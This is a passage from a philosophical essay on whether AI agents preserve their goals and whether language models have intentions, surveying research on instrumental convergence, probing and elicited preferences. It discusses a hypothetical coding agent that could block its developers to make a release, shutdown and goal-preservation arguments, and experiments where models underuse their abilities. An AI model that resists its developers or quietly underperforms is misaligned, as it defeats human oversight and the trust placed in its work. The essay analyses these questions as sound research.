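Many of the critics have a different model in mind, in which a machine has no intentions, only values that assign a number to each state of the world. Whether such a machine protects its values depends on which values it uses to judge the future. Let *s_t* be the state of the world on day *t*, V_now the values the machine has when it chooses, and V_t the values it will have on day *t*. With E for the expected value and the sum running over days, the machine could try to maximize either of these:

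- **Present values:** E[Σ V_now(*s_t*)]
- **Values at the time:** E[Σ V_t(*s_t*)]

Suppose a robot gets one point for each square metre of wall it paints blue, and can paint ten a day. On Monday night it can keep these values or replace them with values that give it one point for each clean tool. If it replaces them, it will spend Tuesday cleaning fifteen tools.

| Choice on Monday night | Score by present values | Score by values at the time |
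|---|---|---|
| Keep the values | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Replace the values | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 15 = 25 |

A robot keeps its present values if it scores both days by them, but replaces them if it scores each day by the values it will have on that day. If the second kind of robot could install values that award a thousand points for doing nothing, it would choose those over values that reward clean tools, and score 1,010.

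The robot that keeps its values cares only about blue paint. It keeps them because otherwise it wouldn't paint on Tuesday, so it doesn't need a separate drive to protect them. If another robot were going to finish the wall anyway, the first robot would score 20 either way and be indifferent to the change. A robot that never looked beyond Monday would also be indifferent, since both choices would score 10.

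In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and co-authors compare three kinds of agent that can change their own utility functions. A "hedonistic" agent judges the result of an action by the utility function it will have afterwards, and they prove that it will modify itself. A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and takes into account how a modified version of itself would behave. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current function but predicts results as if it could not modify itself, so it may change its values by accident. For realistic and ignorant agents, changing the utility function is just one way of changing what they will later do.

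Everitt and co-authors also show that giving a perfectly rational agent the option to modify itself does no harm. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that this result does not hold for agents with limited rationality. Since real machines make mistakes, one that judges everything by its present values could still change those values and end up worse off.

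Some critics think Southan and colleagues have assumed that agents judge each moment by the values they will have at that moment. This seems unfair, because Southan and colleagues never suggest that a new goal would be more satisfying. Their view is closer to a rule that counts a failure only if the agent has the goal when the failure occurs. Under that rule, Ronya has no failures whether she keeps her goal and eats the cake or drops the goal and declines the cake.

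This would be a strange rule for making choices. Nearly every goal carries some risk of failure, so an agent that cared only about minimizing these failures would drop all its goals at once. The rule works better as an account of what coherence forbids, because an agent with no goals can't neglect the means to them. This is also a more charitable reading of Southan and colleagues, who claim only that dropping a goal is permissible.

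The instrumental principle doesn't determine how a machine should evaluate future outcomes. In expected-utility theory, agents normally evaluate them by the values they hold now, so the critics are right that a standard maximizer that plans far enough ahead will usually protect its goals. But it does so partly because of how it evaluates outcomes, and not only because it is rational. Machines may well turn out to work this way. People seem to judge many future outcomes by their current values, and some researchers doubt that anyone has found a satisfactory design for a useful agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. These are reasons to expect that the machines we are likely to build will preserve their goals, but Bostrom's thesis was meant to apply to almost any intelligent agent.

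### How strong the tendency is

A machine that judges the future by its present values might still have better options than protecting those values. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we don't know. Gallow represents each possible set of desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be, then spreads probability over these functions. This determines how likely Sia is to choose each option in a given decision if she is ideally rational. If there are *n* options and she is more than 1/*n* likely to choose one of them, instrumental rationality biases her towards it.

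Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. So no means is rational for every possible agent, and the convergence thesis can only be a claim about what is likely. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom conjectured. She is also biased towards leaving less to chance and having more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. Even with the bias towards preserving desires, Sia may be unlikely to preserve them, because an option can be more likely than each alternative and still be improbable.

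One of Gallow's examples shows how changing a goal can be the best way to achieve it. Sia must press one of two buttons each turn, and her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. If she always does what she currently wants, she will press the left button twice in four turns. If she always acts to keep her original goal, she will press only the right button and never achieve that goal.

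Other agents can also make it worthwhile for an agent to change its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that adopts the goal of always honouring contracts because this makes it easier to strike deals. The change serves the values it already has, since other agents will cooperate only if its goal has really changed.

Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Protecting a goal has drawbacks too. If protecting its values left the robot time to paint only nine square metres over the two days, it would do better to let them change and settle for the ten it paints on Monday.

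In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals, so the convergence argument needs an account of promotion. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that both kinds undermine the argument's alarming conclusions.

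Sharadin focuses on acquiring extreme amounts of resources, but we can ask the same question about Marian's button. Pressing it raises the chance of a blue wall compared with going straight to bed, but not compared with hiring a reliable painter to finish the job tomorrow. So whether keeping a goal promotes that goal may depend on which alternative we compare it with.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

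- **Goal realization:** certain things would make many agents' goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal pursuit:** many agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the convergence thesis don't establish its catastrophic version. Even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, it is doubtful that the agent will pursue it, because agents have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Thorstad is writing about power, but the point applies equally to goal preservation. Keeping a goal plausibly does usually help to achieve it, but how far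 an agent will go to keep it depends on what else the agent cares about.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The coding agent might have two goals, to make the Friday release and to respect its developers' wishes. Blocking the developers would help with the release but defeat the other goal. If the agent cares more about their wishes, then given its present values it should let the release go.

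## Whether language models have intentions, 2023 to today

Those who argue over goal preservation assume that the machine has a goal. It is still an open question whether a coding agent built on a language model has one, since neither its message about the release nor its instructions show that it intends to ship anything.

### From predicting text to running tasks

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. The input is text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. Developers first adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting existing text, often trillions of words of it. They then use sample conversations and people's rankings of the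 network's answers to adjust the numbers further, so that it follows instructions. To write a reply, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that carries out commands in its text. It can then open files, run tests or search the web, and it reads the results before writing more. Some agents also store notes for later sessions.

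A model trained this way would write sentences about intending even if it intended nothing, because people's writing is full of them. A novelist who writes "I shall leave for Paris tomorrow" may have no plans to travel. A model that predicts a character's next line may have to work out what the character intends, but it need not share that intention. The coding agent's message could just be the kind of sentence that often appears at that point in a project.

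Asking the model doesn't help much, since its answer is more text, though there is some evidence that such answers can be accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and checked how its reports about itself changed. In some conditions, the model noticed the insertion and named the concept correctly. But if its reports are right only in some conditions, we can't use them alone to determine whether the agent has decided to ship anything.

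### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but that it is an open question whether they have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires both.

They take five conditions for representation from rival philosophical theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and owe their role to a selection process, such as training. Much of their evidence comes from a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a second network that tries to read information from the first one's internal activity.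 The probe identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model played equally well after an opening move that its training games never used, so it hadn't simply memorised games. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the internal state for one square, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

Later work suggests that the Othello model relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent picture of the board. This is a good reason to doubt that it has a full model of the game, but a weaker reason to doubt that it represents individual squares.

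Representation isn't enough for intention, however, since a road atlas represents places but has no intentions. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein cite coding agents as striking evidence of dispositions to act. These agents break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write a list of steps and then follow it. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour, could naturally describe the list as the agent's intention.

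Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave the question open, for four reasons:

- Users assign the agent's goals.
- Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
- Training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a request, with no clear order of priority among them.
- Small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

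The first reason matters little for the instrumental principle, which applies to an end however the agent came to have it. An employee can intend to ship a release that her manager told her to ship. The second reason matters less than it seems to, because an agent is incoherent at a particular time, and so can be incoherent within a single session. An agent with stored notes might also resume the same plan in a later session.

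The other two reasons are more serious. If writing "get the release out" instead of "ship the release" would have led the agent to work on something else entirely, it is doubtful that the agent had settled on anything. Goldstein and Levinstein consider such instability potentially the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

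These replies have different consequences for the coding agent. If each session is a separate agent, Wednesday's agent may intend the release while Thursday's doesn't, and neither need be incoherent. If the agent's real end is to please the user, a review that the user will never ask about isn't a necessary means to that end, so the agent can skip it without violating the instrumental principle.

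### Directing and predicting

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for intentions inside language models. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains how intentions differ from beliefs. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should change to fit what is in the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there should lead a person to change what is in the fridge. An intention directs action, and it can also concern the distant future and leave details open. Williams takes two more features from Bratman, which are that an intention can commit the agent to one option and guide further planning.

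Williams considers two kinds of internal state that researchers have found. The first is a "function vector", which represents a task. If a model reads the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", it continues with "down". When researchers extracted the state responsible and inserted it while the model was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". So the state makes the model produce an opposite, rather than just recording that the earlier words were opposites, and it is abstract enough to work on new words.

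The second kind comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025 on its model Claude. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A state representing "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. This state influenced the words leading up to "rabbit", and when researchers suppressed it, Claude became unlikely to end the line with that word. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) also changed a rhyme and the words before it by intervening at the end of the preceding line. They found the effect in models with as few as one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

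It is harder to say whether the "rabbit" state directs the text or only predicts it. The state may be a forecast of how the poem will continue when the model is reading someone else's poem, but it helps produce the word when the model is writing its own. Williams therefore suggests that the state's role may change between reading a prompt and writing a reply.

Training history may also matter. Some philosophers think a state has the function of doing something only if it exists because it did that in the past, as hearts exist because they pumped blood. In pretraining, developers reward a model for predicting existing text, so a state that helps with this may direct the model's own writing only as a side effect. Later training can reward text that the model has produced, which could select for states because they direct its writing. If so, directing the writing would be the function of such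 states in some models and only a side effect in others.

Ward (2026) proposes, in work on neuroscience and psychology, that directive representations help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions vary. Researchers could test for such a representation in Claude by changing a word in the middle of its second line and checking whether the line still ends in "rabbit". If Claude reaches the same ending by a new route, that would suggest the representation is directing the line, since a mere forecast should change when the evidence does.

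Williams finds the evidence of planning fairly strong but the evidence of commitment weaker. In the rhyming case, a state for producing a rhyme activates states for particular rhyming words, which looks like moving from an end to possible means. But at the end of the first line, states for other endings, such as "habit", are active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them influence what follows. Because the program picks each token partly by chance, the same model might end the poem differently on another run. Claude seems to lean towards one ending without ruling out the others, whereas someone who intends to spend her holiday in Denmark has ruled out spending it in Thailand.

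Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people plan in much the same way. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps an attractive Plan B available, and the alternative influences how they proceed. This is a fair point about influence, but a person with a Plan B has still settled on Plan A. "Rabbit" having more influence than "habit" doesn't show that Claude has settled on anything.

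A coding agent may be a better candidate for having intentions than the poet, because it can write its plan down. A plan in its text or notes affects each later step, much as the stack of plans did in a BDI program. The commitment could then belong to the whole system rather than to any state inside the network. But a BDI program executes whatever is on its stack, while a language model can read its plan and do something else.

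### The case for full agency

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are much less cautious. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put it, their thesis is that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, are "full-blown cognitive agents with beliefs, desires, and intentions". Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, which starts from everyday descriptions of what models do:

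1. We can reliably tell when a person has answered a question, and by the same standards language models answer questions.
2. Answering a question is something one can do only with a background of beliefs and intentions that make sense of it.
3. So whatever justifies us in saying that models answer questions also justifies us in saying that they have beliefs and intentions.

According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever hold that discoveries about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They also treat desire as a cluster of typical features, such as acting in ways one believes will bring something about, being pleased when it seems to happen, and noticing information that bears on it. A system needs enough of these features but not all, so a model that felt no pleasure could still have desires.

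Critics will resist the first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument, which depends on "answer" being literally true of language models. We say that a ticket machine "tells" us when the next train leaves, but we don't mean it literally, and nobody infers that the machine intends to inform us. The flexibility of the models' replies gives some support to the literal reading, and a coding agent that rewrites its plan after a failed test gives more. But a sceptic will say that whether the description is literal is the point in dispute.

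Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish *which* intentions a model has. Someone who says she will come to a party without intending to come has still spoken intentionally. Similarly, the coding agent's message might show that it intended to post a message or reassure its user, but not that it intended to ship the release. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the agent can violate the instrumental principle, but it didn't necessarily do so on Wednesday.

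### Goals in the eye of the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. They begin with a measure that scores a system's goal-directedness by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it pursues the goal optimally. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly, while one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering fits the goal as well as any other behaviour. They think technical changes could deal with cases like this.

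They see a deeper problem in how finely we describe goals. The mouse may want to get this piece of cheese, get any cheese, end its hunger, or keep the cheese from other mice. The coding agent's goal might be to ship by Friday, to ship a properly reviewed release by Friday, or to have its user believe that it has shipped. All three goals could predict the same behaviour for most of the week, but only the second requires a review. Other agents make the problem harder, because if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

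Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't reveal its goal, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese, though nothing inside it represents cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's stored numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a useful but limited warning, because the Othello probe read a network's activity while it was working, and activity may reveal what the stored numbers don't.

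Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system. Several interpretations can be equally good if each predicts what the system does. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to identify their goals.

The problem of fine description applies to people too. The swimmer may want to race or only to please her coach, and either motive would lead her to register. We could learn more by seeing what she does when the coach leaves the club. Likewise, we could tell the coding agent that its user will never check whether the release went out. Such tests will never narrow the possible descriptions to exactly one, but they can rule out some that fit the earlier evidence. This suggests that attributions of goals are always somewhat imprecise, which is a weaker conclusion than saying they depend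 on the observer.

### A model in a maze

A small experiment combined both kinds of evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B whole mazes as text and had it navigate to a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. There were ten mazes for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each maze ten times. A standard search algorithm calculated the best moves for comparison.

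The model made an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest mazes and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model seemed to respond to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

Arghal and colleagues also added keys, which the model picked up automatically if it stepped on them:

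| Maze | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Same maze without the door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to the instrumental principle. The model always fetched the key when it was a necessary means and usually left it alone when it wasn't. But useless keys still attracted it. In the maze without a door, 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In the maze with two paths, it reached the goal slightly less often than the 75.5 per cent of the time it did in an identical maze with no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

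They then used probes to reconstruct the model's internal representation of the maze. The better type of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. Its estimates of where the model and the goal were fell less than two steps from the true positions on average. An average of 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often went wrong because it misrepresented the maze, not because it had stopped heading for the goal.

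That figure calls for some caution because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in a fairly open maze, so some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with about 87 per cent in the real maze. If the map accurately captured the model's beliefs, it should explain the moves better than the real maze does. Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing a single position for the model and the goal hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several likely positions, the maps did fit the moves better than the real maze did, though accepting more positions also makes the test easier to pass.

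The probes also detected traces of plans. A probe applied to the model's activity just after it had reasoned about a maze predicted the model's next move 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. Longer plans were harder to detect, and probes predicted them better from activity before the reasoning than after it. The best probe of that earlier activity predicted all of the first five moves 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

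None of this quite amounts to finding a goal inside the model. The instructions specified which square was the goal, and a model that only had to describe the maze would presumably represent that square too. The decoded plans are closer to intentions, but a probe can read information that the model never uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal states, its choices changed only if they intervened in every layer at once, so they leave open whether the decoded states cause its moves.

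Probing is still promising for the coding agent, which has no readable store of beliefs like a BDI program's. If a probe showed that the agent wrongly represented the review as finished, its failure to request one would be a factual mistake rather than means-end incoherence.

### What it would take to have an end

Some sceptics about machine minds set a higher standard than the instrumental principle requires. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for what they help it achieve over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin denies that most of them have desires in a fuller sense, because designers specify their goals and the systems don't develop an integrated set of their own. But the instrumental principle applies to an employee who ships a release because her manager told her to,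 even if the release isn't part of an integrated set of her own goals.

The principle also requires a means-end belief, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on in a given context, as a cautious engineer may plan for a heavier load than she expects. The coding agent might treat "this requires requesting a review now" as true while writing its plan and ignore it in every other setting. If it only accepts the claim, it lacks the belief the principle requires, even if it has the intention.

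If Cappelen and Dever are right, the coding agent can have ends as the swimmer does, and the next question is whether the release is one of them. On Goldstein and Levinstein's view, that depends on how stable the agent's pursuit of a release is. We could test this by rewording the assignment, interrupting the work or blocking the first route, and seeing whether the agent still works towards a release. If the agent then skips the review, we also have to decide whether it has failed to act on its end or never had that end, since the skipped step is part of the behaviour we are interpreting.

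Williams's mixed verdict fits the standard formula less easily, because under the formula an agent either has an intention or lacks one. Suppose states favouring the release and states favouring tidier documentation both influence the coding agent, and neither settles what it will do. The agent would then have something like an end, but only to a degree. Fogal's idea of rational pressure, which also comes in degrees, would describe such an agent better than a strict requirement.

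On Rajcic and Søgaard's view, whether an agent is incoherent would depend on the observer, just as its goal does. One colleague could say that the agent intended the release but neglected the review. Another could say that it intended to keep its user happy and did everything this required. If both descriptions predict the agent's behaviour equally well, neither colleague is mistaken, and the agent has violated the principle only under the first description.

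## Experiments that compare what language models prefer with what they do

Evidence about a coding agent's ends, beyond the skipped review itself, would help colleagues who disagree about what the agent intended. Researchers have looked for such evidence in two ways. Some assign a model a goal and measure how fully it pursues that goal. Others ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, infer a ranking from its answers, and check whether the model does more for higher-ranked outcomes.

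The Friday release is an assigned goal because it comes from the agent's instructions. If the agent also tended to pick "the release ships on Friday" over other outcomes, that would be an elicited preference. An assigned goal or an elicited preference is not necessarily an end. To show that a model is means-end incoherent, an experiment would have to show that the model has an end, believes that something is a means to it, and does not intend to take that means.

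### Using one's abilities on an assigned goal

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may not be using the ability it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's score with the score it could reach by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

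Suppose random choices produce towers that average 15 cm, and a model averages 16 cm but could average 17 cm if it worked as carefully as it can. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it builds as well as it can.

Everitt and his co-authors tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times. Each reading had a random error of around a tenth of the block's height, and the researchers told the model in its instructions that repeated readings would help. They also tested how well each model could measure by having it estimate the height of a single block in a separate task.

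Every model took fewer measurements per block when it then had to build a tower than when measuring was the whole task, and most built worse towers than they could have. The amount of text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the drop. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height. After measuring each block once, it wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each but would proceed "for now", and it then built a poor pair of towers.

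This is much like the swimmer who knows about the form and leaves it blank. But extra readings, though helpful, weren't a necessary means, since one reading of each block might have been enough, especially for towers that had to be only roughly equal. The model may also have had competing aims. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to limit the length of their answers and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter and better when they told it to "really go for it", though still well short of what its abilities allowed.

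In the same experiments, models also often took the means to their goals. In another task, models had to plan two towers and build them while some of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. In the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, the model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way. Everitt and his colleagues ran the block experiments in March and April 2025, partly on models from 2024, so the lapses are weak evidence about current agents. Even for those models, the experiments show only that the instructions contained a goal and that the models omitted a useful step.

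### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, elicited preferences from 23 language models by asking them to choose between possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

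They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce these frequencies. In the model they used, which is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until they fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers then test them on choices that they left out of the fitting.

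Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences were also highly coherent by the standards of expected-utility theory. They formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples that Mazeika and his co-authors sampled.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for something closer to means-end reasoning. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. One starting situation might lead to the good outcome 70 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. Larger models tended to value each starting situation in proportion to the value of its likely outcomes, but this pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. The result resembles Hume's claim that desire spreads from an object to its causes. Both leave open whether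 anyone will act, since a model can rate a promising situation highly without intending to bring it about.

A further test asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. The ranking therefore predicts free answers as well as multiple-choice ones, but both are still only statements of what the model would choose.

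Larger models were also more averse to outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed, which may remind readers of Bostrom's argument about goal preservation. Mazeika and his co-authors note that this doesn't show models resisting changes to their values. The same caution applies to the whole method. Most people would rank world peace above a parrot, but few intend to bring about either, so even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't establish that a model has an end.

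### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model's rankings guided its work, we might expect it to do better work when an outcome it prefers depends on that work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four areas: people of different religions, animals of different species, people of different countries, and political policies. An outcome in the first three areas might be saving 60 giant pandas, or curing 1,000 people from a named country of a terminal illness. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

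The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry was the best. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and area, or 8,400 in all. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

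The judges picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). This excludes ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 pairs. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result like this would mean little if the models couldn't vary the quality of their work or the judges couldn't detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons. In the first, both prompts promised to fund care at a children's hospital, but one added a plea to try as hard as possible. In the second, one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". In the third, one prompt promised to fund something harmful and the other mentioned no sponsor. The table gives the percentage of untied pairs won by the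 prompt described first in each comparison, which in the first comparison is the one with the plea.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Plea for effort over no plea | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" over "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
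| Harmful outcome over none | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, and "world-class" did so in 10. The plea also changed the texts, for instance by making the failure reports about 66 words longer. Preferred outcomes made them less than two words longer, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

Zhou and Ackerman considered several other explanations. Wider gaps between the two outcomes in the ranking didn't reliably produce more wins, which suggests that the outcomes weren't simply ranked too close together. The models also seem to have had room to improve, because the plea for effort easily beat the plain children's hospital prompt, while a preferred outcome didn't beat it. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. A preferred outcome also brought no reliable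 benefit on tasks with objectively correct answers. On one programming benchmark, the models solved 57.7 per cent of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent for a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent with none.

The comparison with harmful outcomes, however, shows that models can respond to what their success would bring about. Their entries were worse when success would lead to harm, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than taking them from each model's ranking. A low rank by itself did not make entries worse, even though the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. The models may therefore have been reacting to familiar kinds of forbidden request rather than weighing how much they disliked the outcome.

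This is strong evidence that these rankings don't work as incentives for this kind of writing, at least in the models tested, which didn't include the most capable ones. It is much weaker evidence of means-end incoherence, because the experiment doesn't show that any model intended to save the pandas or had the relevant means-end belief. According to the prompt, a sponsor will provide funding if the entry wins, but someone else might pay for the pandas anyway, and a model might reasonably doubt that the sponsor exists. Even a model that believed the whole prompt wouldn't have to think extra effort was necessary, since its ordinary work might win and its best work might lose, and it isn't incoherent to want an outcome very much without doing everything that would make it more likely.

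### Advice, refusals and money transfers

Other researchers have found that preferences do affect what models do, though not in every kind of task. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and separately to rank half of them directly. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.91. The researchers then tested each model in fresh conversations, so its earlier answers couldn't influence it.

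All five models recommended the recipients they preferred. The correlation between their advice and their earlier ranking was 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to support, and 0.80 to 0.91 when a user asked how to divide 100,000 dollars. The models also refused more often to give such advice when they ranked the recipients low, and three of them gave different reasons for refusing. When these three refused to choose between recipients they ranked high, they nearly always said the decision was a personal one for the user, but they gave that reason in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals involving the recipients they ranked lowest.

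The models' advice is weaker evidence of how they act than these correlations suggest. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. The second prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to consult their own preferences. Recommending a recipient is more like restating a ranking than taking a step towards an end.

Slama and her co-authors came closer to testing whether models take the means to their ends. They gave models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks, in which models had to use tools or find security flaws, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences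 affected performance. This fits reasonably well with the results for essays and translations. In the question-answering task, the models were told how to earn the donation, so it is easier to attribute to them the belief that a correct answer was a means to it. But a wrong answer may only show that the model misread the passage, and misreading a passage is different from neglecting a known means.

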